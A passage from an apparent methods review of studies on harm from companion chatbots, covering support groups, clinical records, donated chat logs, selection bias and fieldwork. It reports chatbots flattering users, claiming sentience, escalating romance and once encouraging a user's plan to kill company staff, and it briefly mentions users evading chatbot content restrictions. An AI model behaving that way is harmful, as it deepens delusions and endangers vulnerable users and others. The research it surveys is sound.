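Recovery forums, where people try to stop using a chatbot, attract a somewhat different crowd. *Understanding Teen Overreliance on AI Companion Chatbots Through Self-Reported Reddit Narratives* (2025) describes teenagers who quit Character.AI and came back days or weeks later. In 36 cases, they asked others how to stop. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) covers users' attempts to break the habit. Deleting the app or the account worked for some. Spending more time with other people helped all four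 users who tried it to break an attachment to a companion, but none of the three who tried it to stop role-playing stories. Seven people are far too few to base advice on, but a survey could test whether the difference holds. Researchers recruiting from such forums will mostly meet people who find it hard to quit, since those who stopped easily have little reason to join.

### Why a support group cannot give a rate

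Everyone in a group formed around harm has been harmed or is close to someone who has, so researchers cannot use the share of members with the problem to estimate how common it is among users in general. Dividing the group's membership by the number of users does not give a reliable estimate either, because most people who have been harmed will never have heard of the group.

Growth in membership is no better as a measure of harm. In 2025 Futurism counted just over two dozen active members in the support chat that formed around the Human Line Project. Michigan Public (2026) reported about 200 that January, and The Hustle later reported about 400. Harm may well have been growing, but so was press coverage, and each article told more people where to find the group.

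Epidemiologists can estimate the size of a hidden population from two incomplete lists. Suppose a support group has 400 members, a set of clinics has 100 patients with delusions involving chatbots, and 4 people are on both lists. If the lists are independent, the group contains about 4% of all such people, so the total is about 10,000. But the lists are unlikely to be independent. Clinicians who tell patients about the group increase the overlap, and if 20 people were on both lists, the estimate would fall to 2,000. The method is still worth trying where a group and a clinic can compare names confidentially, if researchers treat the result as rough.

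### Clinicians

Researchers at Aarhus University in Denmark searched psychiatric notes written between September 2022 and June 2025 about nearly 54,000 patients for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes separately, settled their disagreements by discussion, and judged that a chatbot might have made the illness worse for 38 patients. The most common problem was delusions, in 11 patients, followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six and eating disorders in five.

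In Aarhus University's *New research*, the group's leader, Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard, called these cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right. The researchers found 38 patients, about 7 in 10,000, but staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the search could find only cases that someone had written down. He attributes part of the rise over time to staff becoming more aware of the technology. The search terms matter particularly for AI companions, because the search would have missed a nurse's note that a patient was in love with "her Replika" if the note never used the word "chatbot".

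The records still have advantages over posts and interviews. The patients did not volunteer for a study, clinicians wrote the notes for another purpose, and the records include people who would never join a support group. The notes also mentioned 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as for company or to understand a diagnosis. But the researchers acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the 38 would have become just as ill without a chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, shows how hard that is to judge even when clinicians examine one case closely. The clinicians considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause.

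Clinics could get better figures by asking every new patient the same questions about which chatbots they use, for what, how often, and with what effect on work and relationships. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* took a step in this direction by surveying people seeking psychotherapy at a German university hospital, because there were few estimates for patients. A clinic that asked everyone could calculate what share of its patients reported harm, though the result would apply only to people who seek treatment.

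### Families, lawyers and reporters

Relatives can speak for users who have died, are in hospital or do not think anything is wrong. Østergaard has heard from chatbot users since 2023 and "especially from their relatives", according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. But relatives may notice the lost sleep and quarrels while knowing little about months of conversations that comforted the user. A user who lives alone may have nobody to notice these signs.

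Lawyers know of some of the gravest cases. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, alleging dependency, delusions and suicide. Lawyers choose clients with large losses and good evidence, so researchers can learn little about ordinary users from their cases. Clients may also be unable to talk freely while a case is open, and they have a financial interest in showing that the chatbot caused the harm. Their accounts may still be true, but researchers should record whether a participant is suing.

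Researchers can recruit participants through press coverage and through referrals from journalists. The team that studied the 19 people's logs found some participants through public announcements, including a Bloomberg feature on chatbot delusions. Journalists referred others after investigating the events described in the logs. Their checking is valuable because few academic teams have time to confirm that a participant really called the police or lost a job. But reporters pursue cases that make a story, which leaves out harms such as a slow loss of interest in one's friends.

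These recruitment routes reach many of the same people. Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario who spent a month convinced he had found a world-changing mathematical theory, appears in news articles, is suing OpenAI and works for the Human Line Project. A researcher who finds similar stories in a newspaper, a lawsuit and a support group may have found the same person three times. Moore and colleagues also say they interviewed many of their participants for parallel work, apparently the nine-interview study, which shares an author with theirs, so the two studies should not be counted as independent confirmation. Researchers can reduce double counting by asking participants which other studies, lawsuits and articles they have been part of.

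### Public calls and the closure of Soulmate

The wording of a public call affects who answers it. The Stanford project SPIRALS asks on its website, "Have you had a harmful experience with a chatbot?" This is an efficient way to find harm, but hardly anyone whose experience was good will reply. Royal's call, *Recruiting Participants for a Research Study of Users' Relationships*, went to an academic mailing list. It sought "current or former users" of Replika, Character.AI and similar products, as well as people who use ChatGPT or Claude for companionship, and did not mention harm. That should bring in a wider range of experiences, though mainly from people whom academics can reach and who are willing to spend an hour on Zoom.

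Even a neutral call can produce a narrow sample. For *User Experiences of Social Support From Companion Chatbots in Everyday Contexts*, researchers recruited 66 Replika users through Facebook and Reddit in 2019, without payment. Most were single, white and American. One of the two questions analysed was "What do you like about interacting with your Replika?", but none asked what people disliked, so the answers are not good evidence that Replika was harmless.

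Researchers can also recruit users while an event is unfolding. In September 2023, a few days before the companion app Soulmate was due to close, Jaime Banks, a communication researcher at Syracuse University, noticed users discussing the closure on an online forum. According to Scientific American, she obtained ethics approval in about 24 hours and posted a request for participants on the forum, and dozens of users contacted her.

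Banks's *Deletion, departure, death* (2024) analysed written answers from 58 people in the days before and after the closure. Most experienced it as a death, metaphorical or literal, though Syracuse University reports that a few were only disappointed. Many worked out with their companion how to face the end, and most coped by saving its personality and recreating it on another platform. The respondents knew that the chatbot was not a person, which counts against the idea that only deluded people grieve for one.

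If Banks had waited three months, she would have been collecting memories, and people who had moved their companion elsewhere might have remembered the closure as a minor nuisance. Collecting responses quickly did not remove the selection bias, because users who cared little about the closure had little reason to answer a stranger's request. Her participants wrote about either a coming loss or a recent one, so their answers also do not show how any one person's grief changed.

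Companies and regulators will cause more closures that researchers can study. On July 15, 2026, new Chinese rules on emotional dependence took effect, and two chatbots lost their companion features. According to Sixth Tone, Alibaba's Qwen removed them at once, while ByteDance's Doubao gave users three months to move their characters to another app. Researchers with questions ready could have compared users who had time to say goodbye with users who had none. The Character.AI sale may be another opportunity. An ethics board can approve a general plan before a closure is announced, leaving only the details to settle afterward.

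### Asking again a year later

A survey of current users, like a forum, misses anyone who left. It will understate harm if people leave because the chatbot hurt them, and it will overstate how attached users become if people leave because they were never very attached. Some leave for other reasons. Among the teenagers writing about Character.AI on Reddit, 17 had quit because they found it too censored and boring.

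Researchers can find out which it is by starting with a group of users and later going back to everyone, including those who quit. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues did this with their Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Of the 439 who answered again, about a quarter (108) had quit. Those who had used the chatbot less intensively at the start were more likely to stop, so a survey of only this group's remaining users would have overrepresented people who were heavily involved from the beginning.

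The other 743 did not answer the second survey, mostly because they were no longer active on Prolific and the researchers could not contact them. About 60% of the original participants had become inactive, and of the roughly 478 who were still active, 439 took part. Even so, the people who returned had used the chatbot less intensively and had been less satisfied with their lives than those who did not return. The researchers corrected for this with a statistical model of who returns, but such a model cannot fully account for unmeasured differences.

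People who were more involved at the start tended to stay more involved, and those who were more involved a year later had lower well-being, even after adjusting for their well-being at the start. The link was small, with one standard deviation more involvement at the start associated with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower through this path. More involved users also spent less time with other people in person, which accounted for most of the association.

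Zhang, Zhao and colleagues interpret this as AI companions displacing human company. Their data fit that explanation, but they measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot show that it fell. Someone whose friends moved away during the year might have become unhappier and turned to a chatbot as a result. A third survey would help, as would measuring social contact in every survey.

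### Comparison groups

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) recruited 183 people through Prolific and randomly assigned them to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle. Both groups did this for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days and uploaded screenshots as proof. Of the 183, 155 finished.

The two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought the activity had affected their relationships. In the first two weeks, the Replika users wanted company and support more than the other group did, but this difference had disappeared by day 21.

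The control group also helps explain another result. Replika users who saw more human qualities in the chatbot reported that it had affected their relationships more, with a correlation of 0.52. People in the control group who saw more human qualities in a word game also reported larger effects, with a correlation of 0.33. Part of the link therefore seems to come from people who tend to give high answers to both questions, rather than from the chatbot itself.

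This result is compatible with the year-long study. With about 78 people in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a difference of nearly half a standard deviation, many times larger than the associations among Character.AI users. Its participants were also new to Replika and chatted because researchers paid them to, and three weeks is little time to become dependent. The experiment is good evidence that a few weeks of light use does not cause large harm on average, but it did not test what happens to people who choose a companion and talk to it for hours.

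For grave and rare harms, researchers could run a case-control study, which starts with people who have been harmed. They would recruit people who had experienced a delusional spiral, perhaps through a support group, and similar users of the same product who had not, perhaps through a panel. Suppose 60 of 100 harmed users, but only 20 of 100 others, had regularly talked to the chatbot through the night. The odds of night-time use would be six times as high among the harmed users (60/40 divided by 20/80). Researchers could not learn from this study how common such spirals are, but they could identify a warning sign without screening 40,000 people.

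Choosing a fair comparison group is difficult. If the harmed users come from a group that mostly uses ChatGPT and the others mostly use Character.AI, the study will partly compare the two products. Many people also use several at once. One interviewee in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025), which pairs interviews with quasi-experiments on social media data, used Replika, Character.AI, My AI and Pi. Memory can also distort the comparison, because people who blame a chatbot for a breakdown have gone over their use of it many more times than people with nothing to explain. Timestamps in the chat logs would show when people in both groups actually used it.

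## Conversation logs donated by users

Conversation logs show what the chatbot wrote, whereas posts and interviews depend on what people remember and choose to tell. The company stores the logs, but users can usually save a copy. In a data donation, they give that copy to researchers with informed consent. This is the most direct way for an outsider to read the conversations, because neither the companion company nor a forum's moderators need to agree. However, most people do not donate, and donors differ from non-donors.

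### The procedure

For *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected logs from Character.AI users in five steps. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in 2026.

1. The researchers recruited adults through Prolific, the paid panel, and obtained their informed consent. Stanford's ethics board approved the study.
2. Each donor installed an extension for the Chrome browser, which the team had written. It copied the donor's conversations into a JSON file, a text format that software can read easily.
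3. The donor looked through the file and could delete anything sensitive. The extension worked entirely on the donor's own computer, so no conversation reached the researchers at this stage.
4. The donor uploaded the file at the end of the survey, so the researchers could link each log to that person's answers.
5. The researchers kept the files on secure university servers that only they could open.

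Donors review their logs before uploading them because few people remember everything they typed over two years, and they cannot make an informed decision about sharing it until they have looked. But a donor who deletes every message about suicide removes the data that a study of harm most needs. An extension could count the deleted messages without keeping their text, so researchers would at least know how much is missing.

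The analysis can also expose the conversations to another company. Zhang and colleagues ran an open model, Llama 3, on their own server to summarize each conversation briefly, without names, and sent only the summaries to OpenAI's GPT-4o for sorting. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Dash and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-4o the full text of donated ChatGPT conversations. The researchers used an account whose data OpenAI does not train on, and reasoned that OpenAI already had the conversations. That reasoning would fail for a companion app like Replika, because OpenAI has never seen its users' messages. It's better to have fewer copies, because even an edited log may identify the donor or name other people, and a court could demand it.

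### Ways of getting the file

The easiest source is the product's export function. ChatGPT's export gives the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply. When a user presses "regenerate" or edits an earlier message, the conversation splits into branches, and the export contains all of them, including the replies the user rejected. Moore and colleagues, who collected the 19 harmed users' logs, had to choose one branch per conversation, normally the one the user had ended on. This makes a log readable, but it hides how often a user asked again until the chatbot agreed.

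Researchers can also ask users to request their own data under EU law and donate it. Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and the company normally has a month to respond. Karnam and colleagues recruited 300 ChatGPT users through Prolific, told them how to make the request, and collected 138,000 conversations from December 2022 to January 2026. They paid $5 for the conversations, $2 for a survey and up to $5 for other files. About half of the donors lived in the United States, where the GDPR generally does not apply, so they presumably used the export that OpenAI offers everyone.

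The legal right matters more when a product has no export function. In principle, it also covers more than an export does, including any risk score the company has attached to a user. The data Karnam and colleagues list includes conversations, ratings of replies and uploaded files, but no safety records. A European user would probably have to request those records specifically, and might have to argue for them.

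A browser extension works with any website that shows users their past conversations, and researchers can build the redaction step into it. But users have to trust unfamiliar software with their most private messages, and they generally need a computer, while many people use companion apps on a phone. The extension can also stop working when the company redesigns its site.

Donors can also save conversations by hand. Of Moore and colleagues' 19 participants, ten sent JSON files, six sent PDFs, two sent Word documents and one sent a web page. A PDF shows what the chatbot wrote, but usually not the time or the model. Five participants sent only one conversation, so their files don't show how the relationship with the chatbot began.

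Researchers can collect logs during an experiment. *Confiding in AI* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, uses 36,027 turns of conversation from 52 people in Guingrich and Graziano's 21-day Replika experiment. Signs of distress in the logs were associated with declines in participants' self-esteem and social health, but how much participants liked the chatbot was not associated with their well-being. These comparisons were possible because the experiment also measured how participants felt. But participants knew from the start that researchers would see their conversations, so they may have held back.

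Logs that predate the study avoid that problem and can show change over years. In Karnam and colleagues' data, the share of participants who used ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a month rose from about 40% in May 2024 to nearly 70% by mid-2025. Some of that rise could be an artefact of labelling errors. GPT-4o's labels matched the human ones only 72% of the time, so someone who chats more in a month is more likely to receive at least one wrong "companion" label. The average share of each person's turns labelled "companion" is a safer measure, and it rose from 5.7% to 9.1%.

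### The Character.AI study

Zhang and colleagues enrolled 2,836 people, of whom 1,417 were eligible under the same conditions as in the year-long Character.AI study. The survey paid $4, and 1,131 people completed it. The researchers offered another $20 for chat logs, and 237 people (21% of those surveyed) donated 4,664 conversations containing 464,687 messages. The 1,131 respondents probably overlap heavily with the 1,182 users whom the same lab surveyed again a year later, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

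Donors chose which conversations to share, although Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) describes their transcripts as complete. It also gives the number of donors as 244, apparently from an earlier draft.

The study measured companionship in three ways. Of the 1,131 participants, only 11.8% named companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51.0% used terms such as "friend" or "partner" when they described their relationship with the chatbot in their own words. Among the participants who donated their chat logs, 92.9% had at least one conversation that GPT-4o classed as companionship.

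These numbers show that a survey asking people for their main purpose will miss a good deal of companionship. But the 92.9% is less striking than it looks, because the average donor gave about 20 conversations and one was enough to count. If each conversation had only a 12% chance of involving companionship, a donor with 20 would have a 92% chance of at least one. The paper also states that 47.8% of those who named some other main use had such a conversation. The two figures can't both be shares of donors unless more than 85% of donors named companionship as their main use, so the 47.8% may be a share of conversations.

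Fiction makes the logs harder to interpret. Character.AI users often play a part, and a character's troubles can look like the user's. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, includes sample summaries for each topic. One sample for "emotional and social support" describes a user seeking reassurance from "a wise and experienced being" about carrying on a legacy during a conflict, which is almost certainly a story. This topic appeared in 80.3% of donated conversations and romantic roleplay in 68.0%, so researchers should not read the first figure as the share in which a real person needed comfort. Some conversations were plainly about the user's own life. One person recalled being called "bad" by foster parents and asked whether the chatbot could be a "pretend parent".

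The main result on well-being comes from the survey. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower on a seven-point scale than people with other purposes (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.70), after adjustment for intensity of use, age, gender and relationship status. The gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensively and among those more willing to confide in them. People with few close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship, but there was no sign that chatbots made up for this lack. A single survey cannot show whether companionship use led to lower well-being or the reverse.

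Similarly, donors whose logs contained a larger share of companionship conversations had lower well-being, by 0.27 points for each standard deviation increase in that share. The strength of this evidence depends on who donated their logs.

### Who donated and who did not

The researchers had survey answers from all 1,131 people, so they could compare donors with everyone else. They used logistic regression, which estimates how the odds of donating change with each characteristic while holding the others constant. The coefficient for self-disclosure, meaning willingness to confide in a chatbot, is 0.38. Each coefficient is the natural logarithm of an odds ratio, so the odds of donating were 46% higher ($e^{0.38} \approx 1.46$) for someone one standard deviation more willing to confide.

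The last column of this table applies each odds ratio to the overall donation rate of 21%.

| Difference between two users | Coefficient | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Rough chance of donating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single rather than in a relationship | 0.40 | 1.49 (1.09 to 2.05) | 28% |
| Confides more, by one standard deviation | 0.38 | 1.46 (1.22 to 1.77) | 28% |
| Has used Character.AI longer, by one standard deviation | 0.25 | 1.28 (1.09 to 1.52) | 25% |
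| Higher well-being, by one point | −0.19 | 0.83 (0.73 to 0.93) | 18% |
| Uses chatbots more intensively, by one standard deviation | −0.57 | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) | 13% |

Donors were unhappier and more open with chatbots than other users, but used them less intensively. The difference in intensity is the strongest effect, but the supplement is inconsistent about its direction. The text states that donors had "higher interaction intensity", but the coefficient in the regression table it cites is clearly negative, and the table's caption agrees. The text is probably wrong, and readers who rely on it will think that the logs overrepresent heavy users when they underrepresent them.

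Suppose half of all users are one standard deviation above average in intensity and half are one below. Using the odds ratio in the table, about 13% of the heavy users and 32% of the light users would donate. If a chatbot has encouraged self-harm in conversations with 20% of heavy users and 4% of light users (both rates are invented), the true rate is 12%, but the rate among donors is 8.6%.

A researcher who knows how likely each kind of person is to donate can correct for differences in donation rates by weighting each donor. Each heavy user who donates stands for about eight heavy users, and each light user who donates stands for about three. The weighted rate is 12% again. Weighting corrects only for characteristics the survey measured.

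### The Heckman correction

People may also donate for reasons that no survey question covers. For example, someone who has been through a crisis with a chatbot might want a researcher to see it. Such a donor would be unhappier than a non-donor of the same age, gender and habits, and weighting would not reveal the difference. Zhang and colleagues tried to deal with this with a method the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s.

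The method uses two equations. One predicts who donates, using facts known about everybody. The other predicts well-being, which in this analysis the researchers use for donors only. The second equation contains an extra term:

$$E[y_i \mid \text{donated}] = x_i\beta + \rho\sigma\,\frac{\phi(z_i\gamma)}{\Phi(z_i\gamma)}$$

Here $x_i\beta$ is the ordinary prediction of person $i$'s well-being, and $z_i\gamma$ is a score for how likely that person was to donate. The symbol $\phi$ is the height of the bell curve at that score, and $\Phi$ is the area under the curve to the left of it. The ratio $\phi/\Phi$ is large for people who donated despite having a low chance of donating under the first equation. These people probably had some strong unmeasured reason to donate. The correlation $\rho$ measures whether such reasons go with unusually high or low well-being, and $\sigma$ is the spread of well-being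 that the ordinary prediction leaves unexplained. If $\rho$ is zero, the extra term disappears.

To estimate $\rho$ reliably, researchers need at least one variable that affects donation but has no direct effect on well-being. They include it in the first equation but not the second. Without such a variable, the ratio is only a nonlinear function of variables already in the second equation, and the whole correction depends on the assumption that the unmeasured factors are normally distributed.

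Zhang and colleagues' donation equation contains five variables: length of use, age, being single and two for gender. Being single predicts donation well, but it would be a bad choice to leave out of the second equation because single people scored 0.34 to 0.51 points lower on well-being across the full survey, a highly significant difference in every model. Length of use had no significant relationship with well-being, but it barely predicts donation (coefficient 0.07, p = 0.09), so leaving it out instead would not help much.

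The researchers appear to have included all five variables in their well-being equation for the logs, since the equation lists them and the reported degrees of freedom match a model with all five. The correction therefore seems to depend only on the bell-curve assumption. The estimates are also very imprecise. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 95% interval for baseline well-being is 0.61 to 6.71 in the log analysis, compared with 4.31 to 4.83 in the main survey analysis. The donation equation also omits intensity and self-disclosure, which were among the best predictors of who donated.

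The result from the logs is therefore weaker than its p-value of 0.004 suggests. It still agrees with the survey result, which covers all 1,131 people and needs no correction for who chose to donate logs. The link between companionship and lower well-being among these users does not depend on the logs.

A future study could solve the problem cheaply by randomising the payment. If a coin toss decides whether each person is offered $10 or $30 for their logs, the size of the offer will affect who donates but can't be related to how happy they were beforehand. The Heckman correction needs a variable with these two properties.

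### Logs from people who were harmed

Moore and colleagues looked for people who said a chatbot had harmed them. Volunteers uploaded logs through an online survey between September 2025 and January 2026. More logs came through the Human Line Project, a support organisation, with identifying details removed before the researchers saw them. In some cases a relative supplied the log, which is the only way to study a user who has died. One of the 19 people studied died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

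The researchers excluded eight logs in languages other than English, logs that were hard for software to read, such as images, and logs with no sign of delusion. Because all 19 remaining logs contain delusional thinking, the study cannot show how often people who report harm from a chatbot have been deluded.

The 19 logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o. One person accounts for 31% of the messages and three people for 57%. The team averaged across participants in its main chart so that one person's habits would not dominate.

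The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes, such as "the chatbot claims to be sentient" or "the user expresses suicidal thoughts". Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored the messages from 0 to 10 on each code. A score of seven counted as a match for most codes, but codes about harm required a nine. To check the results, seven team members labelled 560 messages, three people to a message, without seeing the model's answers. Agreement among the humans was 0.613 on Fleiss' kappa, a measure for more than two raters. The model's agreement with the human majority was 0.566, and it gave the same answer 77.9% of the time.

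The model mostly erred by marking too many messages as matches. Of the 560 messages checked, half were ones it had already marked as matches and half were chosen at random. It marked 49 of the 280 random messages as matches, while the human majority marked only 25. The study's percentages may therefore be much too high for some codes. Agreement was lowest for the code for a chatbot misrepresenting its abilities, with a kappa of only 0.08.

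Subject to that caution, more than 70% of chatbot messages contained at least one kind of sycophancy (the paper also gives a figure of more than 80%). In 37.5% of messages, the chatbot told users that they or their ideas had grand significance, and in 21.2% it implied that it was sentient. Even if half of the sentience labels were wrong, the chatbot would have implied sentience in about one message in ten.

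After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message as after other messages. Romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed in a conversation may have been more likely to become romantic.

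Two researchers on the team read every user message that the model had marked as suicidal or violent, and confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal messages and 82 of the 133 violent ones. After the suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help 56.4% of the time. After the violent ones, it discouraged violence 16.7% of the time and encouraged it 33.3% of the time. The paper elsewhere gives 17% for encouragement, probably by mistake, since Moore and colleagues' summary on their website also gives 33.3%. One man believed that a company had killed his AI girlfriend and wrote that he would find a way to kill its staff. The chatbot suggested that he resurrect her first and then, if he still wanted to "burn them", do it with her beside him.

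Nobody knows how often the same behaviours occur in the logs of people who came to no harm. The team published its codes and software, so another group could apply them to logs from ordinary donors, such as those on Character.AI. If chatbots claim to be sentient just as often with people who came to no harm, the claim alone is a poor warning sign.

### Testing newer chatbots on old conversations

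Donated logs can also show how a different chatbot would have replied. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 passages of up to 20 messages from 18 of the participants. They gave a newer model each conversation up to one of the user's messages, asked for the next reply, and had another model judge it on 16 codes. For the user's next message, they went back to the original log, so the new model never continued from its own reply. Because this method tests one reply at a time, it does not show whether a more sensible early reply would have changed the rest of the conversation.

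The original chatbots endorsed delusions or behaved in related ways in 86.2% of the replies tested for this, and GPT-5.4 did so in 15.6%. That overstates the improvement, because the researchers deliberately chose passages in which the original chatbot behaved badly. When they gave the same passages to GPT-4o, which had written most of the original replies, its rate was 50.3%. The drop from 50.3% to 15.6% is a fairer comparison and still large. Other models did worse, including one version of Grok at about 70%.

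The chatbot also failed to discourage self-harm more often in longer conversations. The rate rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the researchers added the 350 messages that came before a passage. Safety tests that use short conversations will therefore make a chatbot look safer than it is in long ones.

The researchers used GPT-5.1 as the judge but reported the kappa of 0.566 from the earlier study, which measured Gemini's agreement with people. GPT-5.1's agreement may be higher or lower.

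Other researchers can apply to use the passages. Software replaced names and other identifiers, and then eight team members read the passages to catch what it had missed. Stanford University's *DelusionEval Controlled Data Use Agreement* (2026) forbids researchers to identify participants, link the data to other sources in ways that could reveal who they are, or pass it on. The released file has 725 passages and 18 codes, while the paper reports 677 passages (including repeats) and 16 codes, so anyone comparing results should state which set they used. The team withheld the longer passages because it could not reliably anonymise them, so outsiders cannot check the finding about long conversations, one of the most important in the paper.

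### What makes donation succeed

A good tool does not guarantee donations. For *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* (2026), another Princeton senior thesis, the student built a browser extension and a website where ChatGPT users could review, redact and donate their conversations. Donors could edit individual messages and would remain anonymous, but nobody donated.

For the thesis, the student instead used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a free chatbot service whose users agreed to share them. The student built a set of 25,000 companionship conversations from it, in which emotional support, daily life and role-play were more common than romance. But WildChat is a poor substitute for companion logs. Karnam and colleagues calculate that nearly 95% of its users had only one conversation, so it hardly includes people who have talked to the same partner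 regularly for a long time. People who know that strangers will read their messages are also unlikely to confide much.

| Project | Whom researchers asked | How they got the logs | Donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 1,131 Character.AI users on a paid panel | Browser extension | 237 |
| Karnam and colleagues | Frequent ChatGPT users on a paid panel | Copy from OpenAI | 300 |
| Moore and colleagues | People who said a chatbot had harmed them | Any file they could send | 19 usable |
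| *Confiding in AI* | Replika users in a paid experiment | Collected during the experiment | 52 |
| *Emotional Risks and Ethical Challenges in AI Companionship* | ChatGPT users | Browser extension | 0 |

 

None of these projects tested what persuades people to donate, and they differ in too many ways to isolate one cause. But the Princeton and Character.AI extensions offered much the same control over the data, so something else probably explains the difference in results. The most likely explanations are payment and an existing relationship. Prolific's members are used to taking part in studies for money, and Zhang and colleagues asked for logs at the end of a survey that people had already begun.

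A small team can afford to pay at that level. The surveys cost about $4,500 and the logs about $4,700, which together come to roughly $39 per donor before Prolific's fees. At the same donation rate, collecting 1,000 logs would require surveying about 4,800 people.

People who believe a chatbot harmed them may instead donate because they want someone to understand what happened. For them, a trusted intermediary probably matters more than $20. The Human Line Project already knew its members, and because identifiers were removed first, they did not have to give their names to strangers.

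Accepting more than one file format also helps. If Moore and colleagues had accepted only JSON, they would have lost nine of their 19 participants. Researchers should also survey people before asking for logs, as Zhang and colleagues did, so they can compare donors with non-donors. Karnam and colleagues made donating conversations a condition of taking part, so they have no non-donors to compare with their 300 donors.

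Logs can disappear before researchers collect them. Some people delete their account to break the habit, and others lose their conversations when an app closes, as Soulmate's users did in 2023. Researchers who interview users before this happens can suggest that they save a copy and decide later whether to donate it.

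## Fieldwork inside the communities

A donated log records one person's conversations with a chatbot but not the influence of other people. Members of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, for example, publish prompting guides, including one on getting past a chatbot's restrictions on sexual content, The Justice reports. A researcher who has only the log may think a user got past the safety features without help, when the user had copied the prompt from a forum.

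Ethnographers can study how a group affects its members by spending months or years among them, talking with them and keeping field notes. These are dated records of what happened, with the researcher's interpretations written separately. Online ethnographers work in forums, chat servers and private messages. They note the rules, who enforces them, the jargon and the subjects people avoid.

Jargon matters even to researchers who only want to search text. For *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 people who had AI partners on general chatbots. One of them said "glow" instead of "love" to the companion to avoid triggering the chatbot's safety responses. Searching that person's log for "love" would make the relationship look less affectionate than it was.

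In Replika forums, Folkmann and Höll, two junior researchers at the IT University of Copenhagen, noticed members discussing how to "train" their companions. "Train" is an ordinary technical term, but most of these discussions seemed to come from middle-aged men with young female characters, and the word also suggested teaching a woman to obey. Researchers need to read a lot to judge which meaning a particular post has.

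### The stages of a study

A fieldworker usually starts with the gatekeepers. Lee and colleagues told moderators about their study before collecting any data and invited them to review the survey and interview questions, which the team then revised several times. A first message should say who the researchers are, how long they will stay, what they will record and who will read the notes. The researchers should also ask at this stage whether the moderators expect to approve the findings.

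A researcher who has a moderator's agreement still has to tell the members about the study, and more than once, because new people keep joining. r/MyBoyfriendIsAI grew from 1,000 members in April 2025 to over 5,300 in July, according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. Lee and colleagues, who collected their data that autumn, reported more than 75,000 members. An announcement in April would have reached at most one in 75 of them. A label on the researcher's account and a regular reminder would reach more.

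Members of a community may change what they write once they know a researcher is present. Fabes points out that Reddit posts reflect a community's norms but not a wish to give a researcher the expected answer, which is an advantage of collecting posts without joining. A fieldworker can check whether her presence has changed what people write by comparing posts from the weeks before and after she announces herself. If posts about regret halve after the announcement, the absence of a topic from her later notes is weaker evidence that members have nothing to say about it.

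Fieldwork can also expose the researcher to harassment. Folkmann and Höll describe a young woman who posted a formal request for interviews in a Replika forum. One of her future interviewees then shared a chat in which he told his Replika that he found the young woman attractive and imagined her and the Replika fighting over him. She laughed it off in the comments. Folkmann and Höll compared it to catcalling and became more careful themselves. A second researcher on the account and a plan for when to stop replying would help.

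Observation then goes on for months. For *The AI Amplifier Effect* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), one researcher read discussions of AI romance every day from September 2024 to March 2025 on rednote, a Chinese social media platform. The team reviewed more than 500 posts with their comments. People complained that their AI partners forgot things or seemed jealous, and they argued about whether an AI relationship counts as cheating. The researchers wrote interview questions on each of these subjects, which they might not have thought to ask about without reading the posts.

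Interviews are easier once people know the researcher, and they can also make people more willing to share their logs. *The Arc of Artificial Romance* and *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, both from September 2026, appear to describe the same 16 people, who had romances with chatbots between the ages of 18 and 25. Diary studies normally begin with the diary, but *The Arc of Artificial Romance* began with the interview so that participants could decide whether they trusted the team before sharing screenshots of their chats. Thirteen of the 16 then shared excerpts, according to *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, and one of them offered a complete chat history.

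That is 81%, compared with 21% of the Character.AI users whom Zhang and colleagues asked at the end of an online survey. The comparison isn't a fair test because the 16 had already agreed to talk about their relationships, they could earn up to $30 more, compared with $20 for the survey users, and most gave selected excerpts. Still, the gap is large enough that a team planning a donation study should try interviewing people first.

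Researchers can check their interpretations with members near the end of fieldwork. Lee and colleagues sent their interviewees an early draft and asked for comments. They had also stopped calling people "users", because members felt that the word belittled their relationships. Members can correct mistakes that outsiders cannot see, but they may also want unflattering findings removed. Researchers can invite comments without giving members a veto, and report any remaining disagreement.

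Researchers should also plan how they will leave. Members should know the date the researcher will stop taking notes, what will happen to the notes, and how to withdraw from the study. When the researcher leaves, a member who has confided in them for months and hides the AI relationship from family may lose one of the few people they could talk to about it.

### Rule 8 of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI

Rule 8 of r/MyBoyfriendIsAI bans discussion of whether chatbots are conscious. According to the forum's description, members voted for this rule, and the forum's rules cover posts written by both members and their AIs. The Justice reports that members are supposed to report an offending post instead of arguing with it.

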